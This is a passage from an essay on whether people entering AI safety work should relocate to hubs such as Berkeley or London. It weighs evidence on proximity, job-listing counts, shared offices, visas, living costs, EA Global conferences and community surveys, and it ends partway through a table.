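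This is the most direct evidence that being nearby spreads ideas between organisations. However, phone location data can't show whether two people talked, or what they talked about. A citation shows that one company knew about another's work, so citations are a better measure of whether work gets noticed than of whether research improves.

Lin, Frey and Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, used about 20 million papers and 4 million patents to compare teams whose members work in the same city with teams spread across several. Remote teams produced less of the work that later researchers cited without also citing the older work behind it, a sign that it had changed the direction of its field. Their members were more likely to share technical tasks, such as analysing data, than to develop the idea together.

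People choose distant collaborators for particular reasons, though. A project that needs data from six hospitals will have a scattered team, and it probably wouldn't overturn a theory even if everyone worked in one place. The disadvantage of remote teams may also be out of date. In *Disrupting Science* (2022), Frey and Giorgio Presidente found that it had disappeared since about 2010, as tools for remote work improved. Frey worked on both studies, so the results probably differ because of the choice of data and methods. These conflicting results give little basis for advising an AI safety team to avoid remote members.

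The best evidence on junior staff comes from a single company. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied software engineers at a large American firm whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Some teams sat together, while others were split between the buildings. While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received about a fifth more written comments on their code than engineers on split teams. Most of that gap disappeared when everyone began working from home during the pandemic, so it probably came from sitting together rather than from another difference between the teams.

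This feedback took time, so engineers who sat together wrote less code. The loss was greatest among senior engineers, who did much of the teaching. Engineers who sat together also tended to get smaller pay rises at first and larger ones later, which is consistent with people giving up some immediate output in order to learn. Measuring only the first year's output would have made proximity look harmful.

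Both halves of this result matter to AI safety organisations because they are short of supervisors. A junior researcher probably learns faster sitting beside a senior one, but the senior researcher gets less done. The effect depends on sharing an office rather than a city, so someone who moves to Berkeley and works alone should expect none of this feedback. Having even one team member in the other building reduced the comments that the rest gave each other. The data come from before AI coding agents, which may now answer many of the questions a junior engineer once asked a colleague.

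### Being noticed and finding the right job

A move cannot improve work that is already finished, so Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat used such work to measure attention separately from output in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space*. They studied papers and patents that 9,483 elite life scientists had completed before changing institution. After the moves, citations to the earlier papers rose markedly at the new location and stayed about the same among other scientists at the old one.

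The papers had not changed, so the new colleagues were evidently reading or remembering work they had previously overlooked. The scientists were already eminent, and strangers had plenty of other ways to hear about them. A new researcher with few readers may gain more from meeting potential ones, though she also has fewer finished papers for them to discover. The result also suggests that people who leave a hub keep most of the attention they earned there, which should reassure anyone who can spend only a year or two in Berkeley.

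None of these studies measures job matching well. A larger cluster has more employers, so an interpretability researcher who would have settled for general machine learning work in Leeds might find an interpretability team in London. That could matter more for her career than a 5% or even a 22% rise in output. A better match would also be easy to mistake for a productivity effect, because people do more when a job suits them. Moretti allowed for differences between firms, which removes some of the benefit of joining a better employer, so his estimate would understate the total gain for someone who moves to change jobs.

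No one seems to have published a causal study of how moving affects AI researchers, in safety or in any other part of the field. Even the 2026 papers by Murata and Nakajima and by Si and Wang are about inventors and life scientists. AI safety researchers post most of their papers and much of their informal discussion online, where someone in Nairobi can read them the same day as someone in Berkeley. Proximity should therefore matter less for published ideas than it did in the patent data. It may matter more for what people don't publish, such as failed experiments, hiring plans and opinions of other researchers.

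A funder that pays for relocation could collect better evidence cheaply. If it had more suitable applicants than grants, it could award the grants by lottery and follow everyone in the lottery for three years, tracking job interviews separately from the quality of their work. MATS could do the same with its waiting list. If moving increased only the number of interviews, the funder might get the same result for less money by introducing people to employers remotely.

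## What living in the Bay Area or London offers, and what it costs

Someone deciding whether to move needs to know how many jobs each place has, whether outsiders can get into the offices where people in the field work, and how much the move would cost.

### Where the jobs are

*Jobs*, an online vacancy list for people who want to work in AI safety, gives a location for each post. Between 20 February and 6 March 2026 it added 56 AI-related jobs and training places, not counting grants or posts in other causes such as animal welfare. The table counts a post in every row that applies, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

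| Location | Jobs and training places | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | 21 | 38% |
| London | 8 | 14% |
| Washington | 8 | 14% |
| Remote | 9 | 16% |
| Anywhere else | 18 | 32% |

Half of the job advertisements named the Bay Area or London, and 39% named none of the three cities. The sample covers only two weeks, so one employer can distort the results. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco placed seven of the 21 Bay Area advertisements, and without them the Bay Area's share would fall to 29%.

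The 80,000 Hours job board gives a larger but less precise count. In November 2026 it showed 274 open roles at employers working on AI, but it lists regions by employer, not by job. Employers listed only on the US West Coast had 94 of the roles, and those listed both there and elsewhere had another 85, so the West Coast's share was between 34% and 65%. The same method puts Britain's share between 18% and 25%, but the board lists Google DeepMind only under the UK, even though the company also advertises safety jobs in San Francisco.

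Employers' own hiring pages suggest a similar concentration. AIS Hiring Snapshot found 69 roles in June 2026, and its *Coverage roster* attributes 39 of them to Goodfire and the Center for AI Safety, both headquartered in San Francisco.

All these counts probably miss jobs in other countries. 80,000 Hours says its board under-represents roles outside the US and UK, partly because its staff are less able to find and check vacancies in other languages. The counts also leave out jobs that employers fill privately. If those go mostly to people who live nearby, the hubs' real share of jobs is higher than job boards show.

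### Four cities with different work

Berkeley and San Francisco are about 45 minutes apart. Berkeley has most of the independent technical groups, including Redwood Research, METR and FAR.AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco. In a guide for newcomers to Berkeley, community members ES and Vaidehi (2022) described the city's effective altruism scene as more focused on AI and San Francisco's as broader, with more professionals.

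London has Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and GovAI, so it covers both technical and policy work. It also has openings for beginners, with fellowships or courses making up three of its eight entries in the *Jobs* list. But London depends heavily on a few employers. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) found that the AI Security Institute alone posted 215 jobs on the 80,000 Hours board in three years, more than half of all postings from public institutions worldwide. A change of government policy could therefore affect London's job market more than the loss of any one non-profit would affect Berkeley's.

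All eight Washington posts in the *Jobs* list involved policy. Most federal jobs require US citizenship, so a foreigner's realistic options in the city are think tanks, advocacy groups and the policy teams of AI companies.

In 2024, the London-based AI Security Institute planned an office in San Francisco, saying it wanted access to the Bay Area's technical staff and AI companies, according to CoStar News' *British government's AI safety branch plans first US hub in San Francisco*.

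The wider AI industry also matters to people whose AI safety applications fail and to partners who need work. According to Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza*, at least 122 of the 500 highest-valued AI companies are in the Bay Area, compared with 19 in London.

### Who can get a desk

Much of the contact between organisations happens in shared offices, where researchers from different employers eat lunch together, but living nearby does not guarantee access. In a 2022 guide, ES and Vaidehi warned that the two main Berkeley offices were selective, that newcomers were unlikely to get membership, and that people who were turned down might never learn why. One of those offices, Lightcone, has apparently since closed. A comment added to the guide in 2025 describes how to get into the others.

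| Place | What it is | Ways in |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation, Berkeley | Research centre and shared office | A job at a member organisation, a fellowship, or a short visit arranged by email |
| FAR Labs, Berkeley | Shared office run by FAR.AI | An application form for short visits and long-term membership |
| Lighthaven, Berkeley | Campus for events and programmes | A place at an event or on a programme held there |
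| LISA, London | Shared office for organisations, programmes and individuals | A programme based there, or an application for membership |

Members can usually bring guests too, so knowing someone with a desk may help a visitor more than applying.

Fellowships are the most open way in, because anyone can apply and the selectors look at work as well as connections. Some also take people who aren't researchers. Constellation's Astra Fellowship, for example, had two fellows in early 2026 who worked on building up the field rather than doing research. One of them, Weronika (2026), reported that for the cycle starting in September 2026, Constellation and another organisation, Kairos, would instead run a separate programme for people doing this work, the Generator Residency.

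Some people with access to these offices don't use them. In spring 2024, MATS let 36 fellows choose where to continue their research for about four months. About 45% went to LISA, 11% to FAR Labs, and the rest worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. Of those who signed up for LISA, 58% worked there regularly and 17% hardly ever did. These fellows already had mentors and had just spent ten weeks together, so they needed an office less than someone without those connections would.

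### Visas

For many people, immigration law determines where they live. In 80,000 Hours' November 2026 count, 162 of the 274 roles (59%) were at employers it marks as offering visa sponsorship, but an employer that sponsors some staff may not sponsor everyone. A November 2024 copy of its job board marked sponsorship for individual jobs, across all cause areas. Sponsorship was confirmed for only 20% of the American jobs and 24% of the British ones.

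The usual American work visa for graduates is the H-1B. Most companies have to enter a lottery for it each March, and winners can start work in October. Someone who gets an offer in April has missed that year's lottery and may have to wait 18 months to start. Since early 2026 the lottery has favoured better-paid jobs, which helps AI companies more than small non-profits. Universities and some non-profit research organisations are exempt from the lottery.

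In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. A large AI company can pay that for a researcher it badly wants, but a nine-person non-profit probably can't. The order was due to lapse after twelve months unless the president extended it, so a candidate can ask the employer's lawyers whether the payment still applies before ruling out a job.

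The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no lottery, and the $100,000 order did not cover it. An employer or agent has to apply for the person. Someone without a major international prize must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include published research, reviewing other people's work, an important role at a distinguished organisation, and high pay. A researcher with several good papers and some peer reviewing may qualify, but someone at the start of their career usually won't.

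Britain's Global Talent visa does not require a job offer. Most applicants need an endorsement from an approved body, and the technology route requires three letters from established experts who know the applicant's work. Holders can change employers, freelance or do independent research for up to five years. At 2025 rates, a five-year visa cost £5,941 per adult, nearly all of it a charge for using the health service. The O-1 and the Global Talent visa are both easier to get with an established reputation, so a researcher who is unknown to employers may also struggle to qualify for either visa.

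For couples, the rules on whether a partner can work may matter more than any of this. The partner of a Global Talent holder can take almost any job in Britain. In the United States, the partner of an O-1 holder cannot work without a separate work visa, and the partner of an H-1B holder can work without one only in certain cases, mainly once the H-1B holder is well on the way to permanent residence. A couple who move to Berkeley on an engineer's O-1 may therefore lose the other partner's salary.

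### Rent, pay and family

In 2022, ES and Vaidehi put the rent for a private room near the Berkeley offices at $1,600 to $1,800 a month, and half of a shared bedroom at $900 to $1,200. A one-bedroom flat in San Francisco cost around $3,500 a month by late 2025, and a room in a shared London flat cost about £1,000.

Higher pay covers part of the extra cost of living. In a 2026 advertisement for a recruiting job, 80,000 Hours offered $136,000 to $176,000 in San Francisco, $119,000 to $155,000 in Washington and $104,000 to $135,000 for remote work elsewhere in the US. At the bottom of the range, the San Francisco salary is $32,000 higher than the remote one, which might leave an extra $1,600 a month after tax. That would pay for a room in a shared house, but not for a second bedroom and a nursery place, since full-time care for one baby in San Francisco can easily cost more than $2,500 a month.

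In 2026, GovAI advertised a hiring associate job on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* at £74,000 to £85,000 in London or $120,000 to $136,000 in Washington. London pay buys less than it appears to for immigrant parents whose visas bar them from public funds, because they usually can't claim England's 30 hours a week of free childcare.

People with an offer face much lower costs than people who move hoping to get one. In its advertisement for a *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, OpenAI asks for three days a week in its San Francisco office, but it helps new staff relocate. Anthropic, advertising a policy job in San Francisco, Washington or London, expected staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office. That minimum is about five working days a month, so someone with a family in Leeds could take the London job without moving.

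The largest expense can be supporting oneself while looking for work. Of 18 MATS fellows who answered a survey about five months after the 2024 extension ended, three had no paid work, even though they had research experience, mentors and contacts. Someone who moves without any of those will probably need enough savings to last at least as long.

### A budget for three months in Berkeley

Suppose Ruth, the software engineer from Leeds, takes unpaid leave to spend twelve weeks in Berkeley. As a British citizen, she can normally visit for up to 90 days without a visa. She may attend meetings and interviews but not work, and even an unpaid work trial could break the rules. The prices below are illustrative. The rent is higher than the 2022 figures to allow for inflation and a short let.

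| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Return flight | $900 |
| Room in a shared house, 3 × $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Food, 3 × $700 | $2,100 |
| Desk in an ordinary co-working space, 3 × $300 | $900 |
| Local transport and phone, 3 × $200 | $600 |
| Insurance and US travel authorisation | $440 |
| Reserve of about 10% | $1,060 |
| **Spending on the visit** | **$12,000** |
| Take-home pay given up, 3 × $4,500 | $13,500 |
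| Rent on her flat in Leeds, 3 × $1,000 | $3,000 |
| **Total** | **$28,500** |

Well over half of the total does not depend on Californian prices. If Ruth could sublet her flat and keep working remotely for her British employer, she would save $16,500. But she would have less time to meet people and would need legal advice about working from the US as a visitor.

A two-week trip during her annual leave would cost about $2,700, less than a tenth as much. She could arrange a dozen meetings in advance and visit one of the shared offices as a guest. The three-month stay makes sense only if she expects something from it that takes months, such as a joint project with a researcher who can later say how she works. If she doesn't arrange a collaborator or a desk beforehand, she could easily spend most of that time in a café.

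### Whether to move before getting a job

The best argument for moving early is that many teams find it hard to work with people remotely. In an online discussion, *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a member of the three-person team behind LessWrong guessed that remote work would make them 30 to 40% less productive even if they only built website features. They spent much of their time deciding what to do, and he thought being in the same room mattered far more for that. Small research organisations often do this kind of work, and they have few managers to coordinate remote staff.

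People also give up less by moving when they are young, before they have a mortgage or a family, and junior staff appear to learn more from sitting beside senior colleagues. Scientists who move away seem to keep most of the attention they earned in a place, so a year or two in a hub may have lasting value even for someone who does not want to settle there.

Another participant in the discussion argued on moral grounds that if AI may be the most consequential development in history, it seems odd to care about it and yet refuse to change cities. Someone replied that employers who believe this should be equally willing to hire people who can't move. The reply is convincing for work that a manager can specify in advance, such as securing a company's servers or building software for evaluations, but less so for a first research job, where the recruit needs frequent help.

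Neither argument is a reason to choose the Bay Area in particular. One former resident in the discussion had been very unhappy there because of the social scene, the cost of living, the difficulty of getting around and the visible homelessness. A Londoner thought London was better on all four counts. Such unhappiness matters professionally too, because people who hate where they live tend to leave. ES and Vaidehi also describe a community that is mostly white and male, assumes people know a lot of jargon, and can pressure them to work long hours.

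People in a concentrated community may also think too much alike. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* points out that the British and Californian groups already have different priorities, and argues that debate between them improves both. A researcher who moves from London to Berkeley gains contacts but may lose some of the independence that made her opinions useful.

For most people who have neither an offer nor a fellowship, the cheapest sensible approach is to apply from home, make a short visit, and move once someone offers them a job, a desk or a project. Moving first is a more reasonable gamble for someone who has savings, the right to work and no dependants, and who could take an ordinary technology job while they look.

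### The case for more hubs

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* focuses mainly on people with settled lives. It proposes shared offices in cities with many technology workers but no AI safety office, such as Seattle, Austin, Denver and Montreal. Each office would house new organisations, independent researchers and remote staff of organisations elsewhere, and would hold events for people considering a career change. A 45-year-old security engineer in Seattle could then meet people in the field, and perhaps join it, without moving her children to another school.

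The post also gives four objections. Anyone able to run such an office well could do other valuable work instead. An office needs a local community to fill it, but the community may not grow without an office. The office costs money. It might also lead people to stay where they are when they would have achieved more in the Bay Area, London or Washington.

The expense is the weakest objection, because one room of desks costs little compared with the salaries of the people using it. The fourth objection is hard to assess because the evidence that clusters raise output is mixed. It also applies only to people who would otherwise have moved, and the proposal is aimed at those who wouldn't. The need for an existing community is a more serious objection. An office can give remote workers company, but its members still won't have jobs if no local employer is hiring and none elsewhere accepts remote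 staff.

Established hubs are also hard to leave. Around 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, considered moving from Berkeley to a cheaper area such as Bellingham, Washington. It stayed, reportedly because the community in Berkeley was too important to give up.

### Zurich, Singapore, Toronto and Cape Town

Newer hubs have offices, events and government support, but so far few advertised jobs. Zurich had two of the 56 posts in the *Jobs* list, one of them shared with three other cities. Singapore, Toronto and Cape Town had none. The board's bias towards the US and UK may explain part of this.

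Zurich has a shared office, PEAKS, with around 15 desks for people in AI safety and effective altruism. Someone who works there says the city has one or two AI safety events a week during university terms. The local group, Zurich AI Safety, was looking for a director in March 2026, so it had enough funding to pay one.

Singapore's clearest achievement was bringing together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries in 2025 to agree on research priorities for AI safety. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, a separate organisation, advertised for a technical lead on AI verification in July 2026. According to *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, the role could be done from Singapore, London or remotely, so a job created by a newer hub may still go to someone in an established one.

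Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its AI Safety Institute, which was hiring a programme manager in Toronto in 2026. Cape Town has a local AI safety group and, since 2025, a research hub at its university. There seem to be no published figures for either city on how many people have entered the field without moving away, which would be the best test of the argument for new hubs.

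Places with an established institution did slightly better in the *Jobs* list. Montreal's two jobs were both at LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Chicago's two fellowships were both at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. With so few positions, this is only weak evidence that a funder who wants more AI safety jobs in a city should consider paying an organisation there to hire people before paying for desk space.

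## Conferences and workshops as places to meet employers

People who live far from a hub can meet many of its employers over a weekend at a conference. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the EA movement, runs the best-documented series, EA Global, each year in San Francisco, London and New York. The conferences also cover animal welfare, global health and other causes, so their figures describe the wider EA community and not just AI safety.

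### A weekend of one-to-one meetings

Applicants fill in a short form about their work and plans. A week or two before the event, those accepted can start using the Swapcard app to write a profile, read other people's and request meetings. The app also has a jobs board, and at career fairs attendees can talk to several employers in one room. Afterwards they can keep in touch by message. A standard ticket costs $500, but students and job seekers can ask for a free one.

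Ruth, the software engineer from Leeds, could search the app for people who test AI models and ask five of them for half-hour meetings. By Monday she might know which teams plan to hire and what they look for. But none of the five would have seen her work, so they could not vouch for her.

Employers' time is scarce at these events. The London conference in June 2025 had 1,596 attendees and probably more than 10,000 meetings, according to *A reflection on EA Global* (Harling, 2025). If each meeting was between two people, attendees averaged about 12 each. But if 100 of 1,600 attendees are hiring and each has time for 20 meetings, there are only 2,000 meetings for the other 1,500 people, or about 1.3 each. In that case, getting into the conference is much easier than getting a meeting with someone who is hiring.

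Volunteers can show an employer more than they could in a meeting, because they work a shift of four to six hours each day. When the Centre for Effective Altruism (2025) marked ten years of EA Global, several of its staff described how the conferences had led to their jobs. Angelina Li volunteered in Boston in 2017, and the director of events, Amy Labenz, wrote down her name as someone who had done well. Five years later Labenz asked her to consider joining the team. Eli Nathan met Labenz while volunteering in 2018 and went on to manage EA Global. In both cases the employer had watched the person do similar work, which isn't possible when a researcher meets someone from METR for coffee.

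### Counting connections

Since 2018, the Centre for Effective Altruism has recorded over 18,000 attendances at EA Global and over 155,000 "meaningful connections", an average of almost nine per attendance. In its evaluations, the Centre counts a connection as anyone an attendee met at the event and now feels comfortable asking for a favour, including old acquaintances they would not have felt able to ask before.

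We can learn little about jobs from this figure. If two people each name the other, they count as two connections, so 155,000 connections could be as few as 77,500 pairs. A connection between two students counts as much as one between a student and a hiring manager. Attendees also report whom they would ask for help, and those people might not give it. Some connections don't last. One attendee had about a dozen scheduled meetings at a regional conference in Utrecht in 2024 and kept in touch with nobody. At his next conference, he looked for people he would have a good reason to contact again, such as someone with whom he had left a question unresolved.

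The number of connections people make is more useful for comparing one event with another. The Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed about 500 people who had attended events in the second half of 2022. The events included five EAGx conferences, which are regional, locally organised versions of EA Global that accept people with less experience. EAGx attendees reported an average of 7.1 connections each, about as many as people at small retreats (6.8), although the retreats cost nearly twice as much per person. The one online conference produced 3.7 connections per person, compared with 7.8 at the in-person conferences, at roughly a tenth of the cost. An online event could therefore still be useful to an engineer in Nairobi who can't get a visa or a travel grant.

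### Before and after EAGxAustralia

A better test is whether people who attend change more than similar people who don't. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who were on the committee for EAGxAustralia 2023 in Melbourne, surveyed attendees shortly before the conference and again about six months later. They asked the same questions of people who did not attend, most of whom they reached through a mailing list and Facebook groups. Thirty-eight attendees and 40 non-attendees completed both surveys.

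The survey did not mention the conference, to avoid leading people towards flattering answers. It asked how many EA events people had recently attended, how many people in the community they could ask for a favour, how much they had donated, and how they ranked different causes. It also asked when they had last taken actions such as volunteering or applying for a job at an EA organisation. Twenty of the questions had numerical answers.

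Attendees changed no more than non-attendees on 19 of the 20 measures. The exception was donations, which stayed about the same among attendees and fell by A$1,263 on average among non-attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh think this result is spurious. The Australian tax year ends in June, so people who give once a year, just before the deadline, would have reported a large donation in the first survey and none in the second. Without the three largest donors among the non-attendees, the difference shrank to A$341 and was no longer statistically significant.

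The result for favours is the most awkward for the organisers because the question closely matches their own definition of a connection. Attendees began with an average of 12.9 people they could ask for a favour. If each had added and kept seven more, the average would have risen by more than half. It did not rise significantly, so either many new connections faded within six months or they replaced older ones. A member of the events team acknowledged that this was interesting, since creating connections is one of the team's aims.

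### What the Australian study could have missed

One reply to the study calculated its statistical power, the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size. If the conference had led one attendee in five to move up a step on an answer scale, for instance from volunteering in the past month to volunteering in the past week, the study would have had only about a 23% chance of finding a significant difference. It would have needed around 200 people in each group to raise that chance to 80%.

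Others pointed out that many attendees go every year. These attendees' answers before the 2023 conference already reflected what they had gained from earlier ones, so a real benefit could look like no change. Two people wrote that their first conference had made much more difference than later ones, but the survey did not ask who was attending for the first time. Attendees also started with more than twice as many friends in the community as the other group and had applied for jobs much more recently, so the two groups might have diverged even without the conference.

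The most important objection for careers is that a conference may help a few attendees greatly and have no effect on the rest. If one attendee in 20 gets a job or a grant through it, a sample of 38 would include about two such people, and 14% of the time it would include none. One person who moved from the bottom of a six-point scale to the top would raise the group's average by only 0.13. Someone who found work in October would probably have stopped applying by the following April, so their answer to the question about job applications could have been counted as a failure.

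The study therefore provides fairly good evidence that the conference did not make most attendees much more active, but almost none about whether it helped anyone find a job. Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest admitting a random half of about 60 borderline applicants. Some readers objected that borderline applicants may gain less than others, and that turning away stronger people at random would hurt them and the event. A lottery for travel grants would be kinder, since the organisers already run out of money for people they have accepted.

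### Jobs and grants that attendees report

In its 2023 survey, the Centre for Effective Altruism also asked people what they had gained, and a staff member scored each answer. Starting a project in a field that EA prioritises earned 50 points. Getting a job, internship or full-time grant earned 20, and meeting someone inspiring earned one. At each event, the three highest-scoring answers made up 20% to 55% of the total score. The scale makes some of this concentration inevitable, but the result fits the idea that a few people gain most of the benefit.

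One person who had attended EAGxSingapore wrote that without it they would never have received funding for independent alignment research or had the courage to apply to MATS, which later accepted them. Another met someone who told them about an internship at her organisation, and they applied and got it. The second case fits Granovetter's account of how acquaintances pass on news of job openings.

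In a third case, which is harder to judge, an attendee met someone who recommended applying for a grant and then evaluated the application, which succeeded. The evaluator may have learned something at the conference that the written application could not show. But an applicant with an equally good project who stayed home would not have had the same chance to explain it.

These stories show that conferences sometimes lead to jobs, but not how often. The organisers asked attendees to estimate how likely the same outcome would have been without the event, which is hard to know, and most did not respond. In February 2026, a new staff member replying to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again* said that measuring effects on careers was a top priority but had only just begun.

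### Experiments on meetings between scientists

Researchers have better evidence on whether meetings lead to joint work. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned Harvard Medical School scientists who were interested in a grant competition to rooms of about 30 to 40 people for 90 minutes of structured discussion. Pairs who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than pairs who had not.

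In absolute terms, the chance that any one pair would apply together rose from 0.16% to 0.28%. A room of 40 people contains 780 pairs, so each session produced about one extra joint application. The estimate depends on few collaborations, and the true relative increase could be as small as 4%. Still, one extra application is a respectable result for an hour and a half, and Boudreau and colleagues estimate that the effect was about a third as large as that of working in the same hospital or clinical area. These scientists already worked near one another and could easily look each other up, so people from different cities might gain more.

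Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used records on 17,467 academics to study the effect, and found that people who would have attended became 16% less likely to write an article with another participant. A Times Higher Education article of the same name reports that a conference raises the chance of such a collaboration from 13.2% to 15.6%, and that the cancellation led to 76 fewer joint papers in the field. People who worked far apart on closely related subjects lost the most, which suggests that conferences matter more to researchers outside the hubs.

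Conferences also bring attention to finished work. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin), a second study of the same cancellation, found that presenting an article raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. A speaker can therefore gain some reputation among people she never meets.

Spending more time together does not always expand people's networks. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* tested week-long workshops meant to get early-career medical researchers from different fields to work together. Participants reported submitting more grant proposals than the control group, but their networks of collaborators grew no larger. They were already keen to collaborate, which left little room for improvement, and the workshops provided little money to continue the projects.

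Most of the people in these studies already had jobs, and none of the studies counted jobs as an outcome. A collaboration is still a plausible step towards a job, because a co-author can later give a reference, but that takes months. A job seeker should probably use a good conference meeting to propose a small joint project, and not expect a job offer from it.

### Gatherings for AI safety researchers

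Among Harvard scientists who met, those in the same specialism were the most likely to collaborate afterwards, so a workshop on one subject should produce more collaborations per conversation than a conference that also covers unrelated subjects. AI safety has several such events. FAR.AI, the Berkeley non-profit, runs Alignment Workshops for researchers from companies, universities and government, often in the same city and week as a large machine learning conference. ControlConf focuses on control research. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds a conference that takes paper submissions, as academic conferences do, so a researcher can get on its programme through her work alone. She may also meet people from AI ethics as well as safety there.

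The most exclusive meetings are for people who are already well established. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Associate and Senior Associate roles with the Events Team*, a 2026 job advertisement, describes a Summit on Existential Security and similar "high-trust, intimate convenings" on AI safety and governance. These meetings are meant partly to lead to new hires and new projects. When someone's name comes up at one, it can work like the start of a closed hiring round.

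None of these organisers seems to have published how many people got jobs through their events. They could find out by asking each employer a year later who it had hired and where it first met them.

### The dispute over who gets in

EA Global has always been selective, but it now accepts most people who apply. The Centre for Effective Altruism published these figures.

| Year | Applications | Approved |
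|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,414 | 68% |
| 2021 | 1,768 | 92% (includes online attendees) |
| 2022 | 5,988 | 76% |
| 2023 | 4,036 | 76% |
| 2024 | 3,460 | 84% |

Reviewers look mainly for applicants who understand EA ideas and have plans that the conference could help with. Since 2024 they have given less weight to understanding EA ideas when an applicant has substantial work experience. Someone who mostly wants to make friends may be rejected. Reviewers may look up an applicant's LinkedIn profile or contact a reference. They also advise applicants who mention a career adviser's recommendation to name the adviser, so knowing someone can help even at the application stage.

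The organisers give several reasons for selecting attendees. People who share some background can help one another more in unplanned conversations, and senior people will stop coming if too few of those conversations are useful. Each place also cost about $1,600 to provide in 2024, far more than the ticket price. The organisers also want to exclude people who have caused trouble before.

Critics reply that the application process deters good people for little benefit. One argued that if 84% of applicants already get in, and many suitable people don't apply because they expect to be rejected, the conference would gain more than it lost by admitting nearly everyone. The organisers answered that without a bar, far more unsuitable people would apply. Neither side has data on this. Employers can decline meeting requests from people who don't interest them, so extra attendees would do the most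 harm at meals and group sessions, where nobody can screen them.

Rejected applicants have a more personal complaint. One called the high acceptance rate "a real spit in the face to previous rejectees". Another argued that admission tracks a person's standing in the community, because the criteria favour people with good career prospects, so a rejection does carry some information. Lizka, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism but was giving a personal view, urged people not to treat the decision as a verdict on their worth or potential, and mentioned being rejected from the first EA conference they had applied to. Both can be right, since a criterion can track standing unintentionally. An employer learns very little from an applicant's admission, since five in six applicants are admitted.

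Lack of money may keep away as many people as rejection does. The 2024 figures imply about 540 rejections. That year, 216 people cancelled because they couldn't afford to attend. About 360 more did not come to the San Francisco Bay Area or London conferences after the organisers refused them travel support, though some may have had other reasons.

The organisers tried to attract more people in 2026. *David Solar's quick takes*, posted before the May deadline, said the London conference already had more applications than the year before and called the bar "more accessible than people often assume". One application covered all three of the year's conferences, and people who were rejected could try again for a later one, according to IvanB. The Centre for Effective Altruism also planned 10 EAGx conferences and at least 23 one-day EA Summits in 2026, across more than 26 countries. People outside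 the hubs can reach these events more cheaply, but most summit attendees are new to EA, so a job seeker there is more likely to meet other beginners than someone who is hiring.

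## What people who got in, and people who did not, report

Conference organisers seldom know who found work through their events, but people in the community have reported in several surveys what helped them. These surveys mostly reach people already involved. People who did not get in have described their experiences in online posts and comments.

### Surveys of people already involved

A 2024 survey of the effective altruism community asked 2,078 people which items on a list had had the largest positive influence on their ability to have an impact in the past year. They could choose as many as they liked. Among those who chose at least one, the most common choices were personal contact with others in the movement (42.3%), the services of 80,000 Hours taken together (34.1%), and EA Global and EAGx conferences (22.9%).

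Having an impact is different from getting a job, and many respondents work on causes other than AI. Some were evidently thinking of their donations, since 19% chose GiveWell, which recommends charities. Answers also varied greatly with how involved respondents were.

| What had helped in the past year | Highly engaged respondents | Less engaged respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact with people in the movement | 60.9% | 17.9% |
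| 80,000 Hours, all services | 31.9% | 37.1% |
| Local groups | 23.8% | 10.9% |
| EA Global | 23.6% | 2.2% |

A 2019 survey asked how many people in the community respondents could turn to for help. The most common answer was none, but 61% of the most engaged respondents had more than ten. Contacts seem to be very unevenly spread, though this comparison is partly circular because the survey gave attending EA Global and organising a local meeting as examples of high engagement.

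In 2024, white respondents were more likely than others to credit personal contact (45.4% compared with 35.9%) and less likely to credit the 80,000 Hours job board (9.2% compared with 15.9%). Women credited the job board about twice as often as men did. People with fewer contacts may rely more on public advertisements. But recent joiners include more women and fewer white people, and they may have had less time to meet anyone.

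A 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy came closer to AI safety, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The funder invited 242 people who did, or wanted to do, work meant to protect humanity's long-term future, and 217 replied. The funder or its advisers already knew most of them. It had asked each adviser to suggest people so promising that the adviser would forgo a $150,000 donation to another good organisation to keep them from being shut out of the field. Nearly everyone in the sample had therefore already impressed somebody with influence over funding.

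Open Philanthropy asked respondents to choose the four factors that had most increased their expected impact, compared with people of similar ability and background. They gave 867 answers. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that specific people received about 30% of the credit, but that figure excludes the 62% of answers that did not name a particular person, organisation, publication or group. Specific people made up only about 11% of all answers. Contacts probably had more influence than this, because the other answers included general ones such as conversations with people in the movement. But the survey had just asked respondents which people had mattered to them, which may have led them to name more people.

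On average, respondents first heard of effective altruism in 2015. Open Philanthropy estimated that people often took another two to four years to become involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. By that standard, someone who has spent six months trying to enter the field is still at an early stage.

No comparable survey of AI safety staff seems to have appeared since, and MATS's survey of its former fellows covers only people who got into the program.

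### Why it matters who answers

Rose calls the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories". Suppose 1,000 people try to enter a field and 100 succeed, 60 of them with help from a contact. A survey of only those 100 could accurately record that help, but it couldn't show whether people with contacts did better than people without them, because that also depends on how many of the 900 who failed had contacts.

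| How many of the 900 also had a contact's help | Success rate with help | Success rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40% | 5% |
| 540 | 10% | 10% |
| 720 | 8% | 18% |

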